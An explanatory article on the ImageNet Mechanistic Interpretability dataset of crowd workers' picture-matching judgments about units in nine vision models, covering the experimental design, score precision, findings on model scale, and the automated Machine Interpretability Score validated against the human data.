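# The ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset of human judgments about units in vision models

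## The question behind the dataset and the task it uses

The ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset is a public collection of human judgments about the inner parts of image-recognition networks. It holds more than 130,000 responses from crowd workers, who tried to predict which of two photographs would make a given part of a network respond more strongly. The responses cover 767 parts in nine networks. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, put the data on Zenodo, an open archive for research files, in July 2023. They had collected it for their study *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted that autumn. The dataset is named after ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs that supplied the pictures.

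### Units, and why researchers study them one at a time

A vision network passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the image. Each filter produces a map of numbers, high wherever its pattern turns up, and researchers call such a map a channel. One channel counts as one unit in IMI. To get a single number for a whole image x, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) average the map over all its positions. For a map A with H rows and W columns, the unit's activation is

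a(x) = (1 / HW) · Σ A(i, j), summed over every row i and column j.

In layers of other kinds, such as those of the vision transformers in the study, a unit is a single neuron.

The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the computation inside a network rather than justify single decisions to an end user. Their approach resembles that of the early neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the cat's visual cortex to find out what each one responded to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for studying vision networks the same way. They worked on InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier from the mid-2010s, and found units that respond to curves at one particular angle. They also saw how the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head. If each unit stands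 for one recognisable thing, a person can start to read the connection weights between units as the steps of an algorithm.

There is also a technical reason to start with units rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that parts of an architecture, such as an activation function, can make the individual neurons special directions. This makes the things a network detects more likely to line up with single neurons, though they don't always. For example, the same InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. They call such units polysemantic and regard them as a major obstacle, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 different connections.

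### Two ways to explain a unit

The simple way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and look at the photographs at both ends of the list, which are called natural exemplars.

The alternative is to make an image from scratch, called a feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, change the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat. Without constraints, this procedure produces fine noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing a person would recognise. Practitioners therefore jitter, rotate or rescale the image between steps, or penalise fine-grained patterns. They may also add a term that makes several images for the same unit differ from one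 another, in case it responds to more than one kind of thing.

*Feature Visualization* recommends synthetic images for separating the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany those causes. A synthetic image contains, in principle, only what raised the unit's activation, while a photograph contains whatever was in front of the camera. The constraints make this separation somewhat less clear, since part of what makes the images legible comes from the person who chose the constraints and not from the network.

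### One trial

A hypothetical unit might respond to feathers. A participant sees nine photographs on the right of the screen that activate it strongly, such as a parrot, an owl and a goose on a lawn, and nine on the left that activate it weakly, such as a teapot, a motorway and a plate of pasta. These eighteen are the reference images. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. They come from opposite ends of the unit's activation range and might show a pheasant and a filing cabinet. The question on the screen, in the version that Zimmermann and colleagues published at NeurIPS, is "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?"

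The participant chooses one of the two query images by clicking 1, 2 or 3 beside it, with the number showing their confidence from low to high. A coloured frame then marks the correct image. The task is forced-choice, with no "don't know" option, so guessing gives 50% correct. In a second version of the trial, the eighteen reference images are feature visualizations, but the query images are still photographs. Participants need no knowledge of neural networks because they only match pictures. A unit's human interpretability score is the share of answers for that unit that are correct.

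The feather unit also shows a limitation of natural exemplars. Strongly activating photographs of feathers are mostly photographs of birds, so the nine references also share beaks, claws and a lot of sky and foliage. A participant who thinks the unit responds to birds or beaks will pick the pheasant, as will one who thinks it responds to greenery if the pheasant stands in a meadow. Telling these ideas apart would take a more unusual pair, such as a feather boa and a plucked chicken. Zimmermann and colleagues also use feathers to illustrate this problem. Feature visualization is meant to solve it, since a good synthetic image would show plumage without a bird. A unit's score therefore measures how often people predict correctly on the pairs they see, which they can do even with the wrong idea of what the unit detects.

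### The two human studies behind the task

The trial comes from a laboratory study by the same Tübingen group. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people, with natural exemplars as a baseline for comparison. Ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, judged 45 units of GoogLeNet. Each participant worked with synthetic references, with natural references, and with no references.

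Participants did better with the baseline, natural photographs, than with synthetic references. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural references (± 2, two standard errors) and in 82% (± 4) with synthetic ones. Without references they were close to chance. On trials they got right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Units hand-picked for their clarity did not score significantly better than units drawn at random, which is some reassurance that the result does not depend on the choice of units.

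A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, determined much of the format that IMI later used. Experts and lay people performed equally well, so there was no need to recruit specialists. Accuracy rose from 73% when participants saw a single strongly activating photograph as a reference to 91% when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. With synthetic images, the same change improved accuracy less, to 72%.

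An obvious objection is that the comparison favored extreme photographs as references, because the query images were extreme photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks behave on real images, so real images are the right test. That seems reasonable, though limited. They also acknowledge a larger limit, which is that the accuracies may not carry over to less extreme images, because they designed everything to get the best performance possible and took query images from opposite ends of each unit's range. In some cases, they were surprised that participants had answered correctly at all.

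Reviewers and audiences also asked whether people who can match pictures would know what *causes* the activation. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a strongly activating photograph and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square blanked out (with sides 40% as long as the image's). In one copy the square sat where it reduced the unit's activation the most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes rather than its whole face should do well at this task.

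The team recruited 323 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of the authors took the test as experts. The test covered 18 units and five kinds of reference, with nine strongly activating images per trial and no weakly activating ones. Workers were right 67% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% of the time with no references. With natural exemplars, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the crucial patch, they were right 66% or 67% of the time. Always picking the copy whose main object is still visible, regardless of the unit, gives 63%. The experts scored between one and six percentage points higher than the crowd, so inattention does not explain the workers' low accuracy.

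In the same paper, the team repeated the original picture-matching task online with 260 workers. Natural references again beat synthetic ones, with 84% accuracy against 65%, which showed that later experiments could use online workers instead of a laboratory. The 18 units in the covering experiment all came from the 45 in the laboratory study, yet crowd workers given natural exemplars scored only about 66% on the covering task, compared with 84% on picture matching. The tasks differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, a unit can seem well understood when people choose between pictures of different objects, and much less so when they choose between parts of the same object. IMI uses the picture-matching task.

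### Why larger models might have had clearer units

Both of those studies looked only at GoogLeNet, a network with 6.8 million parameters. Vision models had since grown much larger, and some had been trained on hundreds of millions of images, compared with about a million for GoogLeNet. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether this growth had made individual units easier to understand. They found that it had not, though they had two reasons to think it might have.

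Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like those of people. This is one reason to expect their units to be easier for people to recognise, since the models may rely on the same features as people. The IMI paper presents this only as conceivable, and the caution is right, because two systems can agree on every label while relying on different features.

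The other reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units, so that one unit may respond to several unrelated things. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction and have far more features than neurons. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other: when one is active, others look slightly active as well. This interference is low if most features are absent from most images.

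Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all lie along two axes, so at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

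On this view, a larger network has more units, so it can give a feature a unit of its own. Elhage and colleagues even use as a working definition that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition depends heavily on the words "sufficiently large". A larger network may also learn more features, in which case features may share units as much as before.

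Superposition is also a problem for studying units one at a time, because even a perfect account of a polysemantic unit describes a mix of unrelated features. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes features line up with units. They argue that this assumption cannot be entirely wrong, because people do better than chance on the task. Whether single units are the right thing to study is still disputed. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe the focus on single neurons as common in the field and vulnerable to superposition. They compare it with dictionary learning, a family of methods that look for interpretable directions spread over many units. In favour of neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a certain class of ordinary neurons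 in language models gives as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, a leading form of dictionary learning.

### Why the authors released the responses

If scaling up models does not make their units more interpretable, researchers have to design for interpretability, and they need a way to tell whether a change has helped. Human testing is too expensive for this. GoogLeNet, the smallest of the nine models, has roughly 7,000 units. Zimmermann and colleagues calculate that testing them all, at 30 answers per unit, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 US dollars. Their own study sampled fewer than a hundred units per model and cost around 12,000 dollars. A full test would also cover only one network at one point in training, so a researcher who wanted to guide training with human scores would have to keep paying for new scores as the units changed.

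The researchers planned to first collect human scores for a sample of units, then use them to develop an automated measure that agrees with people, and finally optimize models for that measure directly. IMI is the first step, and they released it so that others could attempt the second.

The authors describe the dataset slightly differently in different places. Three proposed uses are worth separating because they require different things from the data.

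One use of the dataset is to train a measure, with the human scores as labels. IMI includes the images and the responses, but users have to find the properties of a unit that predict its score. It deliberately has no fixed split into training and test data, because a measure that must work on unfamiliar models needs a different split from one meant for a single model. The dataset is also small for a modern learning method, with 767 labelled units.

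Another use of the human scores is to *validate* a measure built on other grounds, by checking whether its scores rise and fall with the human ones. A few hundred units are much more useful for this purpose, provided that each human score is reliable. Researchers have used IMI in this way to check the Machine Interpretability Score, an automated estimate based on the similarity between query and reference images.

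The paper's conclusion also calls IMI a "benchmark dataset", which suggests using it to measure progress towards more interpretable models. This is the least direct of the three uses, because the scores cover only particular units in nine existing networks. To evaluate a new network, its makers would have to run the same task on new participants and compare the results with the old scores, or use an automated measure that had already passed the validation.

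## How the human responses were collected and what they show

Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to find out whether making networks larger had made their units easier to understand. The ideal test would compare networks that differed only in size, but published networks rarely do, so the team compared nine well-known ones in four respects.

### Nine models and four comparisons

The nine models range in size from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet. To study architecture, the team compared GoogLeNet with ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 (which has more channels per layer) and DenseNet-201 (which has many more layers). They also compared ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together.

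The third comparison concerns training data. ResNet-50 and ViT-B learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, while their CLIP counterparts, which have the same general designs, learned first from 400 million images in the LAION collection. CLIP training teaches a network to match pictures with captions, so these pairs also differ in their training task. The last comparison is between the ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust one, trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. Earlier work had suggested that robust networks give better feature visualizations.

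The robust pair is the best controlled of these comparisons, and the size comparison is the weakest because GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in nearly every respect. The range of sizes is also modest. A vision transformer about 250 times as large as ConvNeXt-B, with 22 billion parameters, existed in 2023, but its weights were not public. Zimmermann and colleagues think more models would be unlikely to change the findings much, though this is an extrapolation for the largest models.

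### Drawing the units and making the images

The team drew each model's 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit at random within it. They did this so that later layers, which usually have more units in convolutional networks, would not dominate the sample. A channel in a 64-channel layer is therefore 32 times as likely to be picked as one in a 2,048-channel layer, so a model's average score is closer to an average over its layers than over its units.

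The team could sample units from convolution layers, normalization layers (which rescale the numbers passing through) and the outputs of skip-connection blocks. They excluded the very first convolution layers because researchers can read those filters directly. In the transformers, they sampled only the feedforward layers. In GoogLeNet, they sampled only the last layers of each building block, as in their earlier studies. GoogLeNet's units therefore come from a somewhat different selection of layers than the other models' units, which complicates comparisons where GoogLeNet ranks first.

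For each unit, the team ranked ImageNet's training photographs by activation and prepared 20 trials. They used the 180 most strongly activating photographs as references and the next 20 as query images, one per trial. They chose the weakly activating references and queries the same way, starting from the lowest activations. They split each set of references into nine bands by activation and gave each trial one reference from each band, so that the references were similarly strong across trials. The study used ten of the 20 trials and kept the rest for later experiments.

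The synthetic references took more work because existing feature visualization software had settings tuned to GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings did not transfer to other models, or sometimes even between two units in the same layer. One fixed setting would have favored some models, so they ran the optimization for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradients no longer shrank. Then, for each unit, they searched for the strongest diversity term that still gave images at least as activating as the best natural photograph. Generating one batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

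This procedure produced no coherent images for the two vision transformers. A published method for transformers produces legible ones, but it adds large-scale noise to the image, which the team considers equivalent to a random search for activating pictures. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. They left the transformers out of the synthetic condition, so IMI covers nine models with natural exemplars and seven with feature visualizations, for a total of 16 combinations of model and condition.

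### The workers

All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The team admitted only workers in six English-speaking countries who had at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 99% or more. Each worker saw one model under one condition. Workers completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials that had fairly obvious answers. No worker saw the same unit twice. The instructions did not suggest a strategy, such as looking at colors or shapes.

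Recruitment continued until 63 workers had passed the quality checks for each combination of model and condition. With 40 trials each, they supplied 2,520 answers, or 30 for each of the 84 units (ten trials, each answered by three people). The team rejected a worker's answers if any of these applied:

- fewer than four of the five catch trials were correct
- the worker spent under 15 seconds on the instructions
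- the whole job took less than 135 seconds, which is under three seconds a trial, or more than 2,500 seconds
- the worker chose the same position, upper or lower, in over 90% of trials
- the worker needed too many attempts at the practice trials
- the worker had already taken part

On the practice trials, the paper is inconsistent: the main text allows two attempts and the appendix three.

Each job paid 2.79 US dollars, based on a target of 15 dollars an hour, and rejected workers were paid too. The study cost about 12,000 dollars in worker payments and Mechanical Turk fees.

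### How precise one unit's score is

Thirty answers do not pin down a unit very well. If people answer correctly with probability p, the standard error of the share correct over n independent answers is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.8 and n = 30, the standard error is √(0.16 / 30) ≈ 0.073, or about seven percentage points. A unit that scores 80% could easily have a true value anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-90s. If one unit scores 75% and another 85%, the gap is only about as large as the standard error of the gap, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

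Seven points is also somewhat optimistic, because the 30 answers cover only ten pairs of query images, and three people who see the same confusing pair will tend to make the same mistake. The uncertainty is larger for predictions of how people would do on new pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 answers because they were willing to accept a standard deviation of 0.1 in each unit's score. That is reasonable for a study of model averages, but anyone who uses the scores of single units as labels will have noisy labels.

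### What the files hold, and why the counts differ

Each response consists of the worker's choice, a confidence rating and a reaction time. The dataset also includes the query images and the explanations, so a user can reconstruct what people saw. The Zenodo record, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), has one table for responses that passed every check and another for those that failed at least one. The team offers the second table for development and debugging. The download is 1.7 gigabytes.

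Its totals are smaller than the published ones:

| | Zenodo record, version 1.0 | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | over 120,000 | 133,310 |
| Accepted | over 69,000 | 76,000 |
| Units | over 760 | 767 |

Zenodo lists no version of IMI after 1.0, dated 12 July 2023, and the project page of Zimmermann and colleagues lists no later release, so the download probably has the smaller totals. The most likely explanation for the difference between the totals, though only an inference, is that the team collected responses at another difficulty level for two models after the upload. At 60 workers per model and at least 50 trials per worker, that would add 6,000 or more accepted responses, which is close to the difference.

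The accepted total is larger than the design requires. Sixteen combinations with 2,520 answers each make 40,320. The harder trials, described below, add about 16,800 if all seven of their conditions had 80 units and 30 answers per unit. That leaves roughly 19,000 accepted responses unexplained. Practice and catch trials, at least ten per worker, would account for most of these, so the main table probably includes them. This is worth checking before computing any scores, because catch trials are easy by design and could inflate the results.

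Of the 57,310 responses that failed a check, 10,570 failed only because the worker had taken part before. Technical problems had let some people take part twice. These workers may have answered attentively, but they had already practiced the task, so the team excluded their repeat responses and recruited replacements.

The reported unit counts are also inconsistent. Nine models with 84 units each make 756, not 767, and Zimmermann and colleagues gave both 767 and 760 in their July 2023 preprint. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), a follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, lists 96 units each for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The harder trials used 80. Since 80, 84 and 96 are all multiples of four, no mixture of them can give 767, so at least one model must have a different number of units. Part of the excess may come from an oversight in the harder trials,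 where the team failed to keep the same units at every level and so may have added new ones. This is again an inference, and it would not explain the extra units in GoogLeNet.

### The scores

With natural exemplars, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Their accuracy was no higher for any other model than for GoogLeNet, and it was lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant.

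More accurate models did not have clearer units either. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranges from about 60% to 85%, while their interpretability scores vary much less. Accuracy and interpretability were unrelated when people saw natural exemplars, and more accurate models tended to score lower when people saw feature visualizations. The team also ranked the models by how closely their decisions resemble people's, and the models that ranked higher were not more interpretable. This result counts against the first of the team's two reasons for expecting larger models to be clearer.

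In all seven models tested with both kinds of reference, photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did, so the earlier finding about GoogLeNet also holds for other networks. Robust training did make feature visualizations more helpful. The robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher on them than every other model except GoogLeNet, though photographs were still far more helpful for that model.

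Workers' confidence was also a better guide to accuracy with photographs. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all models when workers saw photographs, but for two models at most when they saw feature visualizations, so people who looked at these synthetic images had little sense of when they had understood the unit.

Scores vary far more between units within one model than between models. Two rank correlations help describe these differences. The first is between a layer's depth in the network and its average score with natural exemplars, where a positive value means that later layers tend to be clearer. The second is between a unit's score with natural exemplars and its score with feature visualizations. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

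| Model | Score and layer depth | Natural and synthetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 0.37* |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.27* |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39* | 0.11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | 0.46* |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.31* |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64* | not tested |

Layer depth has a clear effect on interpretability only in the two CLIP models. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. If so, the amount of data does affect interpretability, but the effect doesn't show in a model's average. The CLIP models were also trained on a different task, though, and the study doesn't separate the two possible causes.

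The second column shows that a unit's score depends heavily on how the unit was explained to people, so it would be a mistake to treat an IMI score as a fixed property of the unit. Noise in the scores lowers the correlations, but probably not from near 1 to 0.11.

### How large a difference the study could detect

Before the main experiment, the first authors and some lab colleagues took the test on units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two models differed by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a standardized effect size of 0.1 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67. The team decided that a 10-point gap would matter in practice and asked how many units they would need to detect one.

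They set the significance threshold at 0.01, to allow for up to five tests, and wanted a 95% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. This required 86 units per model. They used 84 because 30 answers for each of 84 units can be split evenly among workers who each do 40 trials.

"No difference" in this study means no difference of around 10 points, so several models could still differ by a few points. On the same assumptions, the design would detect a true gap of five points only about one time in three. The final analysis was stricter because the team corrected for multiple comparisons across all 36 pairs of the nine models.

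The data support the claim that no newer model is much easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, since a model with a 10-point lead would very probably have stood out. But 84 units per model are too few to show that size, data and architecture make no difference at all. The team's statement in the introduction that they found no "practically relevant" differences is the better summary.

### Harder versions of the task

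The 80% average also depends on the query images, which came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. To measure this effect, the team repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images. They took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations (medium), the 95th (hard) or the 85th (very hard), and made the weakly activating image less extreme too. The reference images stayed as extreme as before.

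Accuracy fell sharply from easy to medium difficulty and kept falling after that. The team tested feature visualizations at only one harder level, and only on ResNet-50, and accuracy there fell almost to chance.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe the medium task as only slightly more difficult than the easy one, which is true in percentiles. However, the strong query images in the easy task are among the top 200 of about a million photographs, while an image at the 99th percentile has about 10,000 above it. This gap makes the sharp fall in performance less surprising, but no less important. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, and people who have seen eighteen examples often can't recognize it.

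Nearly every unit scored lower as the task got harder, but the size of the drop was only weakly related to the unit's score on the easy task. A high score in IMI's main data is therefore weak evidence that people could predict the unit's response to more ordinary photographs.

Because of the oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level. The team repeated the analysis on those 63 and saw the same rapid decline.

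They also considered whether the harder task was fair. If a unit responds very strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another, the references would show only the first kind while the query image might show the second, and no participant could be expected to match them. The team argue that the activations of such units should form separate peaks, but in 15 randomly chosen units they found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This is only partly reassuring, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, not from either of the models in the experiment. Two features whose activations overlap can also produce a single peak. The unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars could have a smooth distribution, and if its strongest activations all came from cats, a participant who rejected a car would be reasoning correctly from the references.

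## Automated measures tested against the human responses

To predict IMI's human scores, a researcher has to find suitable properties of the units and choose how to split the data into training and test sets. All the answers about one unit should go in the same set, because otherwise a learning method could memorize the unit's score.

### Predictors that ignore the pictures

Zimmermann and colleagues tried two kinds of predictor to show how others might use the data, one of which was local contrast. They suspected that people would find a feature more easily if a channel's activation map had one sharp peak than if the activation spread across the picture. They measured the average contrast of these maps on ImageNet's validation photographs. In the convolutional networks, the rank correlation between contrast and human score was between −0.24 and 0.14, so contrast was almost useless as a predictor.

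The other was sparseness. A unit that is inactive most of the time may respond to something specific, which people might recognize more easily. The team measured sparseness both as the share of values in a unit's maps that are zero or negative and as the share of photographs for which the map has no positive values. Neither measure was meaningfully related to the human scores.

Both predictors use only the activations, not what the photographs show. A unit can fire rarely, and in one small spot, yet respond to pictures that have nothing visible in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that vision models with more focal activations have more interpretable features. This doesn't conflict with the result for single units in IMI, because they compared six transformers by their averages, with different tasks and with features from sparse autoencoders.

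### A program in the participant's place

Comparing the images themselves worked better. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (October 2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had a program do the matching task using LPIPS, a measure of how alike two images look. LPIPS runs both images through a trained network, in this case the image classifier AlexNet, and combines the differences between their feature maps into one number. For each query image, the program found the most similar of the nine strongly activating references. It then chose the query image with the closer match.

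The team compared the program's choices with those of IMI's participants for units in ResNet-50 and reported the agreement as an AUC (area under the curve). Here, the AUC is roughly the probability that a measure scores a randomly drawn image that people chose higher than a randomly drawn one that they passed over. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. LPIPS scored up to 0.71 for the early layers and lower for later ones. A possible explanation is that LPIPS captures texture and local structure better than the kind of object a picture shows, while later layers tend to respond to objects.

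The program also solved nearly every trial for many units, so its accuracy was useless for ranking them. Klindt and colleagues therefore used a simpler index for the rest of their work, the average similarity among a unit's five most strongly activating images. Directions they found by clustering a layer's activations scored better on this index than single units did. However, they measured this in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, while the human answers concern single units in networks that classify ImageNet photographs. They therefore had no human judgments against which to check the index for these directions.

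### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

David Klindt then proposed a more ambitious version to the Tübingen group, which became the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of 2024. Unlike the LPIPS program, MIS also uses the weakly activating references and gives a probability of answering correctly rather than only a choice.

Zimmermann and colleagues use DreamSim to measure the similarity f(q, e) between a query image q and a reference image e. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Its makers fine-tuned it on people's judgments of which images look alike. The MIS therefore needs no new participants, but it depends on those earlier judgments.

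The next step is to average the similarities between a query image and the nine references in a set E:

s(q, E) = (1/9) · Σ f(q, e), summed over the nine images e in E.

Each query image gets two such averages, one for the strongly activating references E⁺ and one for the weakly activating references E⁻. Their difference indicates which set the image resembles more:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

The trial is easy if the strongly activating query q⁺ has a much larger difference than the weakly activating query q⁻. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1:

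p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]).

The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises as the gap widens. The MIS of a unit is the average of p over 20 trials with different images.

The feather unit can serve as an example again, with a pheasant and a filing cabinet as query images. The similarities here are invented:

| Query image | Average similarity to strongly activating references | Average similarity to weakly activating references | Difference |
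|---|---|---|---|
| Pheasant | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Filing cabinet | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35. The reported scores probably come from dividing this gap by α, whose published value is 0.16, which gives p = σ(2.19) ≈ 0.90. Multiplying by α would give σ(0.056) ≈ 0.51, hardly better than a guess. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is never larger than 4, and multiplying could never give a p above about 0.65. The paper reports groups of units with an average MIS of 0.99, so the scores can't have been computed that way.

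The filing cabinet has nothing to do with feathers, but its likeness to the teapot and the motorway raises p to 0.90. If it had resembled both sets equally, p would have been 0.83. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that people can use the same shortcut by noticing what the weakly activating pictures share, finding it in one query image, and picking the other.

α is the only part of the MIS that the researchers fitted to IMI. They used a random 5% of the units, or about 38, and chose α so that the scores covered roughly the same range as the human ones. Changing α stretches or compresses the probabilities but has little effect on which units rank highest. There was thus very little opportunity to overfit, and IMI served almost entirely as a test.

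### Agreement with people

Automated scores can disagree with each other, and it is hard to know which to believe without testing them against human responses. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares several common scores for sparse autoencoders in vision models, including two designed to measure interpretability. Apart from three pairs, the scores correlate moderately at best.

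Across the units in IMI, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Across the models, the correlation is 0.98. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated both comparisons with LPIPS and with DISTS, another older similarity measure, in place of DreamSim:

| Similarity measure | Correlation across models | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
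| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal for single units but not at all for whole models, partly because some of the errors about single units cancel out in a model's mean.

The figure for models also covers more than the nine models on the standard task. In a footnote, the paper counts 14 conditions, because the team had tested two models in several settings. These extra settings must be harder versions of the task. They can't be the trials with feature visualizations, which the paper analyzes separately, and the human averages in the comparison go down towards 60%, while every model scored about 80% on the easy task. (Two models at three harder levels would make 15 conditions, so one seems to be missing.)

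The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that the MIS can rank models, because including the harder tasks makes a high correlation much easier to get. Suppose the nine easy conditions have human scores spread evenly from 77% to 84%, and the five harder ones from 60% to 72%. A measure that gave every easy condition the same high value and every harder one the same low value would reach a correlation of about 0.91, even though it would never give different values to two models on the same task. The harder tasks use less extreme query images, which look less like the references, so any reasonable similarity measure should reflect the difference in difficulty.

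In the same invented example, though, the crude measure would have a rank correlation of only about 0.83, or 0.86 if it also sorted the harder tasks by difficulty. The MIS reached 0.94, which is some evidence that it also gets part of the order among models right. With feature visualizations as references and no retuning, the correlation across models was 0.95.

### The noise ceiling

The correlation of 0.80 across units is close to the best that any measure could achieve on this data. Each human score rests on about 30 answers and has a standard error of around seven percentage points, so even a measure that knew the true scores would not match the recorded ones exactly. If the true scores have standard deviation t and the random errors have standard deviation e, the highest correlation to expect is

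t / √(t² + e²).

This limit, called the noise ceiling, is 0.81 when t = 0.10 (an assumed value) and e = 0.073. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated it at 0.82 by simulation. They treated each unit's human score as the true chance of a correct answer, drew 30 random answers per unit, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their estimate is, if anything, slightly too high, because the recorded scores already contain random errors and so vary more than the true ones.

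Researchers can use IMI to detect a clearly worse measure, as with LPIPS, but they would have difficulty identifying one that is better than the MIS. A new measure could improve on the MIS by only about 0.02 before reaching the ceiling, and with 767 units, a correlation of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.013. The authors expect that further progress may require more human answers.

In the example above, collecting four times as many answers per unit would halve the random error and raise the ceiling to 0.94. It would also quadruple the cost, unless researchers used the answers more efficiently. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 conference paper, cuts the cost of an evaluation based on related crowdsourced ratings by a factor of about 40. It does this by selecting the most informative images to show people and combining their noisy ratings with a statistical model. If these techniques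 also worked for picture matching, a version of IMI with less random error would be affordable.

Although the MIS is near the ceiling, Zimmermann and colleagues show examples of units for which it is far too high or far too low. Some of these gaps may come from noise in the human scores, since 30 answers per unit are too few to estimate each score precisely.

### Predicting the scores of new units

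Because a prediction made beforehand is more convincing than a correlation with existing answers, Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged. From each model, they took the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged an MIS of 0.99 in both models, and the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 new participants on Mechanical Turk for the usual task.

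People did best on the units with the highest MIS and worst on those with the lowest. Their scores on the randomly chosen units from IMI fell in between, and the differences were significant. The human averages were also close to the predicted values. Across the new units, human scores and MIS had a correlation of 0.85.

This is the strongest evidence for the MIS, because the researchers fixed the predictions before they had any answers. The paper calls the experiment a causal intervention, which overstates it, since the team selected units and did not alter any. Selecting from the two extremes also makes a high correlation easier to reach. The experiment shows that the MIS can find very clear and very unclear units among thousands, which is useful, but it gives little evidence about how well the MIS ranks the many units in the middle.

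### What the score found in 835 models

An automated measure can score every unit in a network. On one graphics card, computing the MIS takes less than an hour per model on average, most of it spent running ImageNet through the network. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, nearly all from the public library timm. They estimate that human testing on this scale would cost over a billion dollars.

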